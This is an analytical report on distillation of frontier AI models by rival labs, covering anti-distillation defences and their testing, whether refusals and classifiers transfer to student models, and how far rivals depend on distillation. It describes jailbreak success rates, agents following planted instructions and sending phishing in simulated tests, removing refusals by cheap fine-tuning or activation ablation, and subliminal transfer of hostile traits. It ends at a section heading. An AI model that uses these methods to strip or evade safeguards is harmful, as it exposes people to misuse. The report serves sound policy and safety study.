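Across 27 combinations of nine defences and three benchmarks, only removing the working from maths answers made a large difference to the student model's performance. Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones was a particularly poor defence, because a lab that did this to everyone would give its customers wrong answers just as often, while the distiller's student would still be about as good at maths and programming.

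Paraphrasing may have failed where Ma and colleagues' rewriting succeeded because the two had different aims. Jiang told the paraphraser to change the wording but keep the content correct, and a student model learns mathematics from the content. Rewriting meant to spoil a trace for training can alter the reasoning steps as well.

Jiang's results may make the defences look weaker than they are. Jiang divides a student's score under each defence by the score of a student trained on the teacher's unaltered answers, so a result near 1 means the defence barely lowered the score. But the student was already a capable model before it was trained on the teacher's answers. If it had little left to learn from this teacher, its score would have stayed high under almost any defence. Comparing each student's improvement over the original model would show more clearly whether a defence had blocked the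 learning. Small differences are also unreliable, since an increase from 91.5% to 93.9% in programming is only four more problems solved.

Jiang tested defences against the least resourceful kind of distiller, who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer comes back. A real distiller could ask several times, compare the answers and discard the wrong ones. A defence that fails against Jiang's distiller would therefore do no better against a real one.

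### A defence is only as good as its test

Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich argue that nobody can say whether such a defence works without first describing the attacker, which they do by the number of requests it can send, the number of different prompts it has, and what the API lets it do. An attacker with more requests than prompts can ask again whenever it gets a bad answer, while one with more prompts than requests has to choose the most useful prompts.

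They tested the argument on antidistillation sampling, using the same models and 5,231 maths problems as Savani and colleagues. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages, which a distiller could easily find and delete before training. This ordinary data cleaning required no additional requests or knowledge of the defence, and it raised the student's accuracy well above the level in the original evaluation.

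The researchers also varied whether the attacker could write the first words of the teacher's response. Some companies' APIs allow this, and Anthropic's did until it removed the feature with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Libon and colleagues conclude that small, realistic changes of this kind are enough to reverse a finding about whether a defence works. Their experiments show that the original test was too easy, but because they used small models and one set of maths problems, they do not show how far a well-designed defence would fail for a frontier model.

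OpenAI's November test avoids part of this criticism because its attackers adapted. But it stopped once an attacker had recovered some reasoning. A fuller test would give an outside team a fixed budget, let it collect whatever it could from the protected model, and measure how much a student model trained on that data improved. The team could use answers, summaries and grades as well as reasoning traces, and could buy data from a reseller.

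Libon and colleagues worry that governments and courts will treat a defence as meaningful protection because it passed a narrow test. They argue that a defence may be worse than none if its owner overstates its coverage, since it can discourage people from building better ones. A regulator would be wrong to accept a 99% reduction in extracted reasoning as proof that a dangerous skill could not spread, because the distiller might already have enough data.

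## Whether distilled copies lose the original's safeguards

Even with enough data, distillation creates the danger the labs describe only if the student model gains dangerous skills and uses them for people the teacher model would have refused. There is fairly good public evidence that dangerous skills can transfer. Whether safeguards transfer depends on the kind of safeguard and on what the student's developer does after distillation.

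### Dangerous skills from harmless examples

In the internal study it described in November 2026, OpenAI fine-tuned two students, both made from the same pretrained model, on a teacher model's work on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One student saw what customers normally see, which is the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. The other had access to the exact reasoning traces. OpenAI compared the students on cybersecurity benchmarks after the fine-tuning and again after a round of reinforcement learning.

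After the fine-tuning, the student with exact traces usually did better, OKdiario reports. After the reinforcement learning, it did better only at the largest computing budget tested and did worse at smaller ones. Asianet Newsable specifies that these were inference budgets, which limit how much computing a model may use while working on a task. The student with exact traces may have learned to reason at length and used up the smaller budgets before finishing, though that is a guess. A well-funded attacker would choose the largest budget, so the result gives some support to OpenAI's conclusion that protecting traces can limit the transfer of cyber skills.

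However, the study compares one distilled student with another, so it measures what exact reasoning traces add to the visible outputs. The safety argument depends on how much a student gains over a model that never saw the teacher's work. If answers and summaries already teach most of the skill, a lab can hide its model's reasoning perfectly and still pass on a dangerous capability.

Anthropic makes the broader claim that general reasoning ability drives a model's performance on nearly every task, and that a model trained on Claude's reasoning therefore also improves at tasks the stolen exchanges never covered. Anthropic uses this claim to explain its finding that harmless exchanges can still teach dangerous biological and cyber skills. It has not published the details of that finding.

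The explanation is plausible because strong models can learn general habits, such as going back when an attempt fails, from material as narrow as a toy arithmetic game. Weaker models tend to copy the length of the reasoning without its substance. The Chinese labs that Anthropic accuses have strong models, so they are among the distillers who would benefit most from harmless exchanges.

An experiment in chemistry provides better evidence. Kaunismaa and colleagues, some of them from Anthropic, published *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* in January 2026. They wrote prompts on subjects closely related to making hazardous chemicals and collected answers from frontier models with their safeguards in place. The prompts were harmless in themselves, so the safeguards were not meant to block them. The researchers then fine-tuned open-weight models on the answers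 and tested those models on the hazardous tasks.

The students closed about 40% of the gap in scores between the original open-weight model and a frontier model without restrictions. The gain was larger with a more capable teacher and with more data. Answers from frontier models also helped more than chemistry textbooks or the open-weight model's own writing, so the students were learning something from the teacher that they could not easily have got elsewhere.

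This largely answers the objection that a teacher that refuses dangerous requests has nothing dangerous to teach. But the refusals still helped somewhat, because the students did not close most of the gap. The researchers scored written answers and did not test whether anyone could carry out the procedures in a laboratory. They also chose prompts close to the dangerous subject, whereas most of the traffic that Anthropic has disclosed concerned software. That difference matters more for biology than for cyberattacks, where it is minor because someone who can repair a program's memory errors already knows much of what is needed to exploit them.

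A distilled model can be dangerous without matching the original in everything, because a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network needs only one of the original's skills. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in a smaller one.

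### Whether students learn to refuse

Anthropic has become more definite that distilled models lose safeguards. In February 2026 it made both an unqualified claim and a more cautious one, that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" them. By September it was saying that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" when an unauthorized lab distils it. The Tribune, paraphrasing the company's October post, says that distilled models "often" circulate without proportional protections. The claim with "often" is the easiest to defend, because trained refusals can transfer if a distiller wants them.

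OpenAI trains refusals into its own models partly by a form of distillation. In a method called deliberative alignment, which it published in December 2024, a model writes reasoning and answers with the safety rules in its prompt. OpenAI then fine-tunes a model on that text with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to apply them without seeing them. In *STAR-1* (2025), Wang and colleagues used a similar method on other developers' models. They had DeepSeek's R1 reason about harmful requests under written safety policies, selected 1,000 of the results, and fine-tuned reasoning models on them. Scores on four safety benchmarks improved by 40% on average, while reasoning scores fell by about 1%.

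A follower could therefore add refusals very cheaply. A frontier lab worried mainly about missing refusals could even publish examples for rivals to train on without losing many sales.

Refusals seem not to transfer when the training data leave them out. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, tested this with political censorship, which, like refusal, is largely learned avoidance. They trained American open-weight models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. On 76 pairs of questions, DeepSeek's censorship score was about 45 points higher on subjects sensitive in China than on matched control questions. The students became better at financial reasoning but were no more censored than before this training.

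If the same holds in the other direction, a Chinese lab that trains a model on Claude's coding work will improve the model's coding without passing on Claude's reluctance to help with weapons. The evidence is limited, since political censorship may transfer differently from refusals about weapons. Yu and colleagues work for CTGT, a company that released one of the finance models with the study and benefits if customers believe Chinese teacher models are harmless. The study also complicates the case that distillation transfers capability, because a student model trained on outputs from its own base model scored the same in finance as one trained by the more advanced Chinese model.

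Distillation can also weaken the student's existing refusals. Every example in a typical set of reasoning data answers the prompt, so training on it makes the student more likely to answer and less likely to refuse, even, to some extent, when a prompt is dangerous. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training on even ordinary, harmless instruction data could weaken a model's safeguards.

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhou and colleagues report that a model DeepSeek had distilled from R1 was less safe than the safety-trained model it started from. DeepSeek owned R1, so the loss of safety was not caused by violating anyone's terms. Any developer who fine-tunes a model on reasoning traces has to test its refusals again and probably repair them.

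### Traits hidden in the data

Refusals might still reach a student through training data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

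Worse traits also passed to student models. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it express hostile views on other subjects. Student models trained on lists of numbers it generated expressed such views in nearly 10% of their answers to open-ended questions, against less than 1% for comparison models.

If hostility can pass through lists of numbers, caution might pass through computer code. But the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. For instance, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not transmit its preference to a Qwen model. The researchers give a mathematical argument for why the starting point matters.

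Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same parameters $\theta_0$, and that a small amount of training moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + d$. Let $J_x$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on a prompt $x$ change when its parameters change. The teacher's outputs on $x$ then differ from the student's by about $J_x d$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

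$$s = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x d,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

$$d \cdot s = \eta\, \lVert J_x d \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever $x$ is about. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore pushes the student towards everything the teacher's training changed, including its preference for owls. When the student starts from different parameters, its own matrix replaces one of the two copies of $J_x$, so the expression is no longer a square and the overlap may be positive, negative or zero.

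Claude and Alibaba's Qwen come from separately trained base models, so training Qwen on harmless code written by Claude should not give it Claude's refusals. This supports Anthropic's claim that safeguards "do not transfer" when a distiller collects only coding and reasoning outputs. But a lab that distils its own model into a copy of the same base may pass on traits it never noticed, good or bad.

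Agents can pick up dangerous tendencies in a similar way. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an experiment by Dang, Xie and Younis, who gave a teacher agent a strong tendency to delete files. They then trained a student only on the teacher's records of safe, unrelated tasks, with every keyword connected to deletion removed. The student still acquired the tendency. Developers who search distilled data for dangerous words can therefore miss a dangerous tendency, so they have to test the finished model.

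### Classifiers and account checks

Anthropic's unqualified statement is right about classifiers and account checks, since neither is in the text that a distiller collects. According to the Tribune, OpenAI says that protections applied to visible answers may not cover extracted reasoning, so a student model could train on material that a filter would have removed.

A lab that distils a rival's model can build its own safety classifier or download one. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight safety classifier, under a licence that lets competitors use it. The release is modest evidence that OpenAI is concerned about safety, since it helps others protect models that compete with OpenAI's own.

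In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and said that adding its risk-control system, which screens requests and answers, made the whole service much safer. Someone who downloads R1 gets the model without that screening, unless they install their own.

Account checks are even harder to preserve, because a developer that publishes a model's weights has no account to suspend and usually doesn't know who is running the model. A hosted Claude would therefore be much better protected against misuse than a downloaded Chinese model, even if both had the same trained refusals.

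### Tests of the accused labs' models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's centre for testing AI models, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It compared R1, R1-0528 (a May 2025 update to R1) and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

CAISI found weaker safeguards in DeepSeek's models than in the American models it used for comparison. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. The American models complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow hostile instructions planted in the material they worked on. In these simulated tests, they sent phishing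 emails and ran malware.

The DeepSeek models had weak safeguards, but they were also well behind the best American models in the skills the labs worry about most. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The results support the claim that DeepSeek's models lacked safeguards comparable to those of the leading American models. They don't show that distillation was the cause, because CAISI did not compare a distilled model with an otherwise identical one. The government also had an interest in the result. The Trump administration called for evaluations of Chinese models in its AI Action Plan, and the commerce secretary presented the findings as proof of American leadership.

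An earlier private test makes it harder to blame distillation. In January 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Cisco, an American networking company, tried automated jailbreaks on R1 with 50 harmful prompts.

| Model | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | 96% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 86% |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% |
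| OpenAI o1-preview | 26% |

Llama did almost as badly as R1, though nobody has accused Meta of building it by copying a Chinese or American rival. GPT-4o also did badly, and it is one of the few models on the American agencies' list that came out early enough to have helped train the first R1. If DeepSeek did distil GPT-4o, little of the trained refusal behaviour was lost, because 86% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4o itself. The gap between o1-preview and R1 is far larger, so a copy of o1-preview could have lost a great deal. Fifty prompts are too few to separate R1 from Llama with confidence, but they are enough to show that both were easy to jailbreak.

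CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, is less informative about safeguards because it focused on capability and censorship. CAISI judged the model the most capable from a Chinese company at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. Kimi censored heavily in Chinese but much less in English. Moonshot could evidently train its model to avoid some subjects, so if the model has weaker safeguards against dangerous requests, it is probably not because Moonshot didn't know how to add them.

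Zhipu's GLM-5.3 comes closest to the copy that the labs fear. According to The Tribune, CAISI assessed it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, able to build end-to-end exploits, which turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. Anthropic says Zhipu had also trained on American models' solutions to hacking challenges.

The case is still incomplete. CAISI's finding, as The Tribune reports it, covers what the model can do but not how often it refuses. News reports also differ on how strongly Anthropic linked the skill to distillation. The Tribune reports that Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities to develop GLM-5.3, whereas The Straits Times says that it "attempted" to distil capabilities from Claude while developing the model. An attempt may have contributed little. Zhipu could help settle this by publishing scores for a version trained without the American solutions.

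### Is open release the real problem?

The most serious objection to the labs' argument is that an open-weight model can be just as dangerous even if its developer never distilled another lab's model. Llama's failure in the Cisco test is one example. Also, even if a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests very well, anyone who downloads the weights can retrain it to remove those refusals.

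In 2023 Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat by retraining it on a single graphics processor for less than $200. Their version of the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that an attacker may not need to retrain at all. They recorded a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it reads a prompt, for harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gave a direction $r$ that was closely tied to refusing. They then removed that direction from every activation $h$:

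$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot r}{r \cdot r}\, r.$$

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, $h = (3, 2)$, and that refusal lies along $r = (1, 0)$. Removing the part of $h$ that lies along $r$ gives $(0, 2)$, which no longer signals refusal but is otherwise unchanged. In 13 open chat models, removing the refusal direction in this way made refusals rare and did little harm to the models' other abilities. The change can also be written permanently into the weights.

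Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and cyber tasks, as a hostile user might. It released the models because even the fine-tuned version stayed below its threshold for high risk and added little to what other open-weight models could already do. By that reasoning, refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are public, and a developer should judge the release by the model's capabilities.

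The same reasoning weakens the fourth premise of the safety argument, that the student lacks comparable safeguards. The premise is true of nearly every open-weight model, distilled or not. But it can be false of a distilled model if the developer keeps it on its own servers and protects it with refusals, classifiers and identity checks. Whether a distilled model has safeguards depends mostly on what its developer chooses to do after training. A government that cared only about unguarded models would regulate the release of dangerous weights, regardless of who made them or how they were trained. That rule would also bind American companies that publish open-weight models, while restrictions on distillation fall mainly on their rivals.

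Better refusals also wouldn't help much against a state that has the model's weights, because it can remove any refusals it doesn't want. CNAS reports that a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system powered by DeepSeek.

The labs' best reply is that distillation lets rivals reach the same capability sooner. CNAS makes this point about China as a whole, which it says can use distillation and other methods to remain "an even faster follower". Suppose a frontier lab builds a model that can find serious flaws in common software, and a follower would take 12 months to match it alone but only six with distillation. If the follower publishes the weights, software companies have six fewer months to find and repair those flaws before anyone can use the model to exploit them. The follower is responsible for publishing, but restricting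 distillation would still have given software companies more time.

Slowing one developer helps defenders only until another releases an equally capable open-weight model, because attackers can use whichever comes first. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 is therefore important. If the model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model available, attackers could not have downloaded the same ability elsewhere, and any months that distillation saved Zhipu reduced the time defenders had by the same amount.

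## How much rivals depend on distillation

Restricting distillation gives software companies more time only if rivals would be slower without it, and nobody has measured how much slower they would be. The American agencies call distillation the core of six Chinese labs' development, while Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks it is helpful but not crucial.

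### Inferring dependence from effort

Anthropic takes a similar view to the agencies, attributing a significant part of the Chinese labs' progress to distillation. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese AI, based on Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. Such papers can show that Chinese researchers distil and how, but they are weaker evidence that Chinese labs depend on distillation, because a lab could distil constantly and still make most of its progress in other ways.

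CNAS argues that capable firms in a highly competitive market would not run such large distillation campaigns unless they were worthwhile. It quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also notes that China has few companies that sell expert data or training environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score. Chinese labs may therefore be using American models as a substitute for what American labs buy from such companies.

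The size of the campaigns shows that distillation is worth paying for, but it is cheap. Lambert estimates that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. Even if all 400 billion were output tokens, they would have cost $10 million at Claude Opus 4.6's list price of $25 per million. CNAS says a frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would make sense for a lab to pay $10 million for a modest improvement. The point about suppliers may also be out of date. Lambert reported in August that the Chinese market for training environments was growing quickly and that American companies were selling to Chinese labs, though he was unsure how large the market was.

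CNAS acknowledges that settling the question would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and no outside analyst has the model, the data or the money to do that. Comparing finished models is a poor substitute. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and software than on abstract puzzles. Distilling the easiest skills would produce that pattern, but so would spending scarce computing power on the skills that sell.

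In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank, combines the labs' counts of exchanges with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from more than 50 benchmarks. SCSP finds that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. It warns that this doesn't prove distillation narrowed the gap. The gap had nearly closed more than a year before the largest campaigns that Anthropic has counted, which supports the warning, though DeepSeek may already have distilled OpenAI's models in 2024.

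Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) supports sanctions but accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign adds to a model. It also reports that American officials believe DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. If they are right, some of the progress that people attribute to distillation came from hardware.

### Lambert's lower estimate

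After Anthropic's February accusations, Lambert argued in Interconnects that the benefits of distillation are very uneven. A lab that has not yet learned to train a particular skill can quickly gain a great deal from a model that leads in it. But most distillation is duller work that several companies' models can do, in which a lab uses many of the teacher's tokens to clean existing data and gets a few good training examples.

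Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were too few to matter for its next model, but that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected enough to improve theirs meaningfully. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, had about 20 billion tokens. Volume is a crude measure, though, because researchers have often found that a strong teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made a student model worse.

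Lambert's main technical argument is that in reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's, and generating them takes most of the computing power. Distilled data may give the model a better start, but its developer still needs chips, tasks and software to run reinforcement learning at scale. Lambert sees distillation partly as a way round the chip shortage, since a lab that has money but can't buy enough chips can pay an American company to do some of the computing.

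In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Lambert applied this reasoning to Zhipu and concluded that distillation was not the major factor in its progress. Zhipu said it had built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, using more training environments, more varied tasks and more computing power. Lambert gave more weight to skilled staff, a narrow focus and, above all, speed of release. Zhipu probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, so the best unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to be much further ahead of Zhipu's than their public models are.

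Lambert wrote this in August, before the September disclosures, which weaken his argument about Zhipu. According to Help Net Security, the agencies say Zhipu took billions of tokens from two American models. Lambert had written that labs can't simply distil training environments, but Zhipu allegedly had Claude write tasks with tests, which are a large part of an environment. Zhipu could therefore have done all the reinforcement learning on its own chips and still have relied on Claude for the tasks its model practised on. Neither Zhipu nor Anthropic has said how many of GLM-5.3's tasks came from Claude.

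Lambert's case is stronger for Moonshot. Its Kimi K3 is about three times the size of GLM-5.3, and he considers it mainly an achievement of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. But Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on 9 June and Moonshot released K3 by mid-July, so Moonshot probably used Fable's outputs only in the last weeks of training. It may have used older Claude models earlier.

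In another Interconnects post, Lambert expects open models to stay close behind in coding, because public code is plentiful and a program can check many of the answers. Developers can therefore improve a model's coding without a teacher model more easily than they can improve most other skills, though coding is also what the accused labs most often sought from Claude. Lambert also has a stake in the argument, since the Allen Institute used other models' outputs to train Olmo 3 and a broad ban could affect its work.

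### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early research suggested that imitating a stronger model would help a rival only a little. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But the models had mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT, and on tasks that the training data did not cover heavily, they closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that developers would do better to build stronger base models.

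Base models have become far stronger since then, and the campaign data in Lambert's estimate are at least a thousand times larger. Reasoning traces also provide a method for the student model to imitate, whereas ChatGPT's answers in 2023 often provided little more than a conclusion and a tone.

DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller Qwen models shows what a model can gain from training on another model's traces. The table gives scores on two sets of mathematics problems, the harder of which is AIME, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token.

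| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matches its teacher on MATH but falls more than 20 points behind on AIME and GPQA, so its MATH score alone makes it look much better than it is.

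DeepSeek also ran a small version of the experiment CNAS wants to see. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through reinforcement learning alone, and the model scored 47% on AIME, while a version distilled from R1 scored 72.6%. Distillation therefore worked much better for a model of that size. But DeepSeek owned R1 and had its full reasoning traces, so a rival working from summaries should expect a smaller gain.

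Anson Ho draws on these results in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. He estimates that distillation could bring a lab close to the frontier across a broad range of skills with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. He calls the evidence patchy. One of his examples, Olmo 3, outperformed comparable open models with six times fewer training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so by Ho's estimate distillation would narrow the two companies' disadvantage but not remove it.

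Ho also describes a way for labs to catch up without distillation, which even a perfect ban on distillation would not prevent. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, partly because they now knew it was possible.

A saving in computing power can be turned roughly into months. Let $k$ be the factor by which distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs, and let $g$ be the factor by which its effective computing power, its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows each year. Distillation then saves

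$$s = 12\,\frac{\log k}{\log g}$$

months. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a saving of 1.5 times is worth about two months, twice is worth nearly four, and five times is worth a little over eight. A follower that is short of chips grows more slowly, so it gains more. At fivefold growth, halving the requirement would save about five months. The conversion treats computing power as the only obstacle, which it isn't, but it suggests that Ho's "several times" would mean roughly six months or more. Lambert doubts that the contribution would be easy to measure in months at all.

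### How far behind open-weight models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

The lag is often longer for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and in simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them.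 AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so their figures don't show that the lag grew between summer and autumn.

Other evidence suggests that the overall lag is longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for. It finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, private testers often run open models through outside hosts, whose versions may perform worse.

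All these figures come from a period when distillation was already happening. Without it, a four-month lag might have been five months, or a year.

### What a complete ban would buy

Suppose a lab releases a closed model that can find serious software flaws, and defenders can use it at once. With distillation, the fastest follower publishes an equally capable open-weight model six months later. If defenders have 1,200 serious flaws to repair and repair 100 a month, 600 will remain when the open model appears.

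The next scenario is a ban that stops all distillation and changes nothing else. The last column of the table adds another developer, which never distils and publishes an equally capable open model in month 9.

| Time that distillation had saved | Open release under the ban | Flaws left at that point | Flaws left at first open release, with the other developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Month 8 | 400 | 400 |
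| 4 months | Month 10 | 200 | 300 |
| 8 months | Month 14 | None | 300 |

If no other developer is close to the leader, a ban matters a great deal when distillation was saving the follower eight months, and much less when it was saving two. If another developer is three months behind the leader, the ban's benefit is at most three months, however much the follower depended on distillation. Leaks also limit the benefit. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's skills, others can freely distil from that developer's model, so a ban that stops five labs out of six may achieve very little.

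The extra months also help only if fixes reach users. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, so software companies would need to use some of the extra time to deliver updates faster, as well as to find flaws. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year might gain nothing from a two-month delay but a lot from an eight-month one. In biology, even eight months may be too short, since developing a vaccine or building a system to detect new pathogens often takes longer.

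### Weak copies and dangerous ones

Critics often say that Chinese models look better on benchmarks than in use. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that open-weight models can be "superficially quite strong" but sometimes generalise less well than proprietary ones. A White House memo in April made a similar claim specifically about distilled models. If this is right, the safety argument is somewhat weaker, because a model that only appears to match Claude can't give an attacker Claude's abilities.

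Kimi K3 fits the description in part. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that it rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI then tested it on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 did so in none. CAISI describes the evaluation as preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks.

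The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the contrast. Claude's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's permitted answers would get many examples of ordinary programming and few of exploits. If so, K3 is evidence against the strongest version of the labs' claim that training on harmless outputs also transfers dangerous skills. But K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had developed its coding ability without distillation and given little attention to exploits. K3 also beat GLM-5.2's score of 24.4%, so K3's general ability may have helped.

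The comparison makes K3 look less dangerous than it may be in practice. To measure what the American models could do, the testers switched off their outer safeguards, which the public can't do. K3 helped with exploits and attacks without refusing. An attacker would therefore choose between K3, which is weaker but complies, and stronger American models that often block such requests.

Reliability also matters less to an attacker, who may need only one success, than to a customer. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. A business wouldn't pay for a programmer with that success rate. But if each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation had no defenders, while real companies have defenders who might notice the failed attempts. But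 open models make repeated attempts cheap. AISI estimates that one run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A rival's model can take many of Claude's customers while it is still far behind Claude at exploits. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do much of the coding and agentic work behind Anthropic's revenue. Axios quotes Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, as saying that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. While copies match Claude mainly at ordinary work, restrictions protect the lab's sales more clearly than they protect the public. As copies approach the original in every skill, the danger and the commercial loss grow together, and the lab's motives become harder to tell apart.

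### Releases after tighter defences

If the labs' defences slowed their rivals, open-weight models should have fallen further behind after the defences improved. Anthropic announced better detection in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was released in June, K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August, and each set a new high for open-weight models in cyber tests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though well behind the strongest closed American models. Epoch's estimate of the overall lag grew from three months to four, but the later estimate averages results from January onwards, so the February measures can't explain much of the difference.

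These releases don't show how rivals would fare under an effective restriction, because the February measures did not stop the flow of data. Alibaba's campaign, the largest that Anthropic has reported, came after those measures. The defences that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October and November may be much stronger. But a lab that collected data in the summer can keep training on it for months, so a model released in late 2026 would show little of their effect. Any slowdown should appear in 2027, first in the skills for which hidden reasoning matters most.

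The restricted Mythos models, which Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil, offer another test. In April 2026, AISI observed unusually large jumps in cyber ability in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it says its measured lag does not predict whether open models will reproduce those jumps. If an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview as quickly as earlier ones matched models that anyone could query, direct distillation was not essential to keeping up. If it takes much longer, distillation may have mattered more than Lambert thinks, though a chip shortage could cause the same delay.

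## The United States government's response and China's reply

In 2023, a company that trained a rival model on ChatGPT's answers risked losing its OpenAI account. By the summer of 2026, members of both parties in Congress wanted foreign companies to risk American sanctions for doing the same thing.

### The White House memorandum

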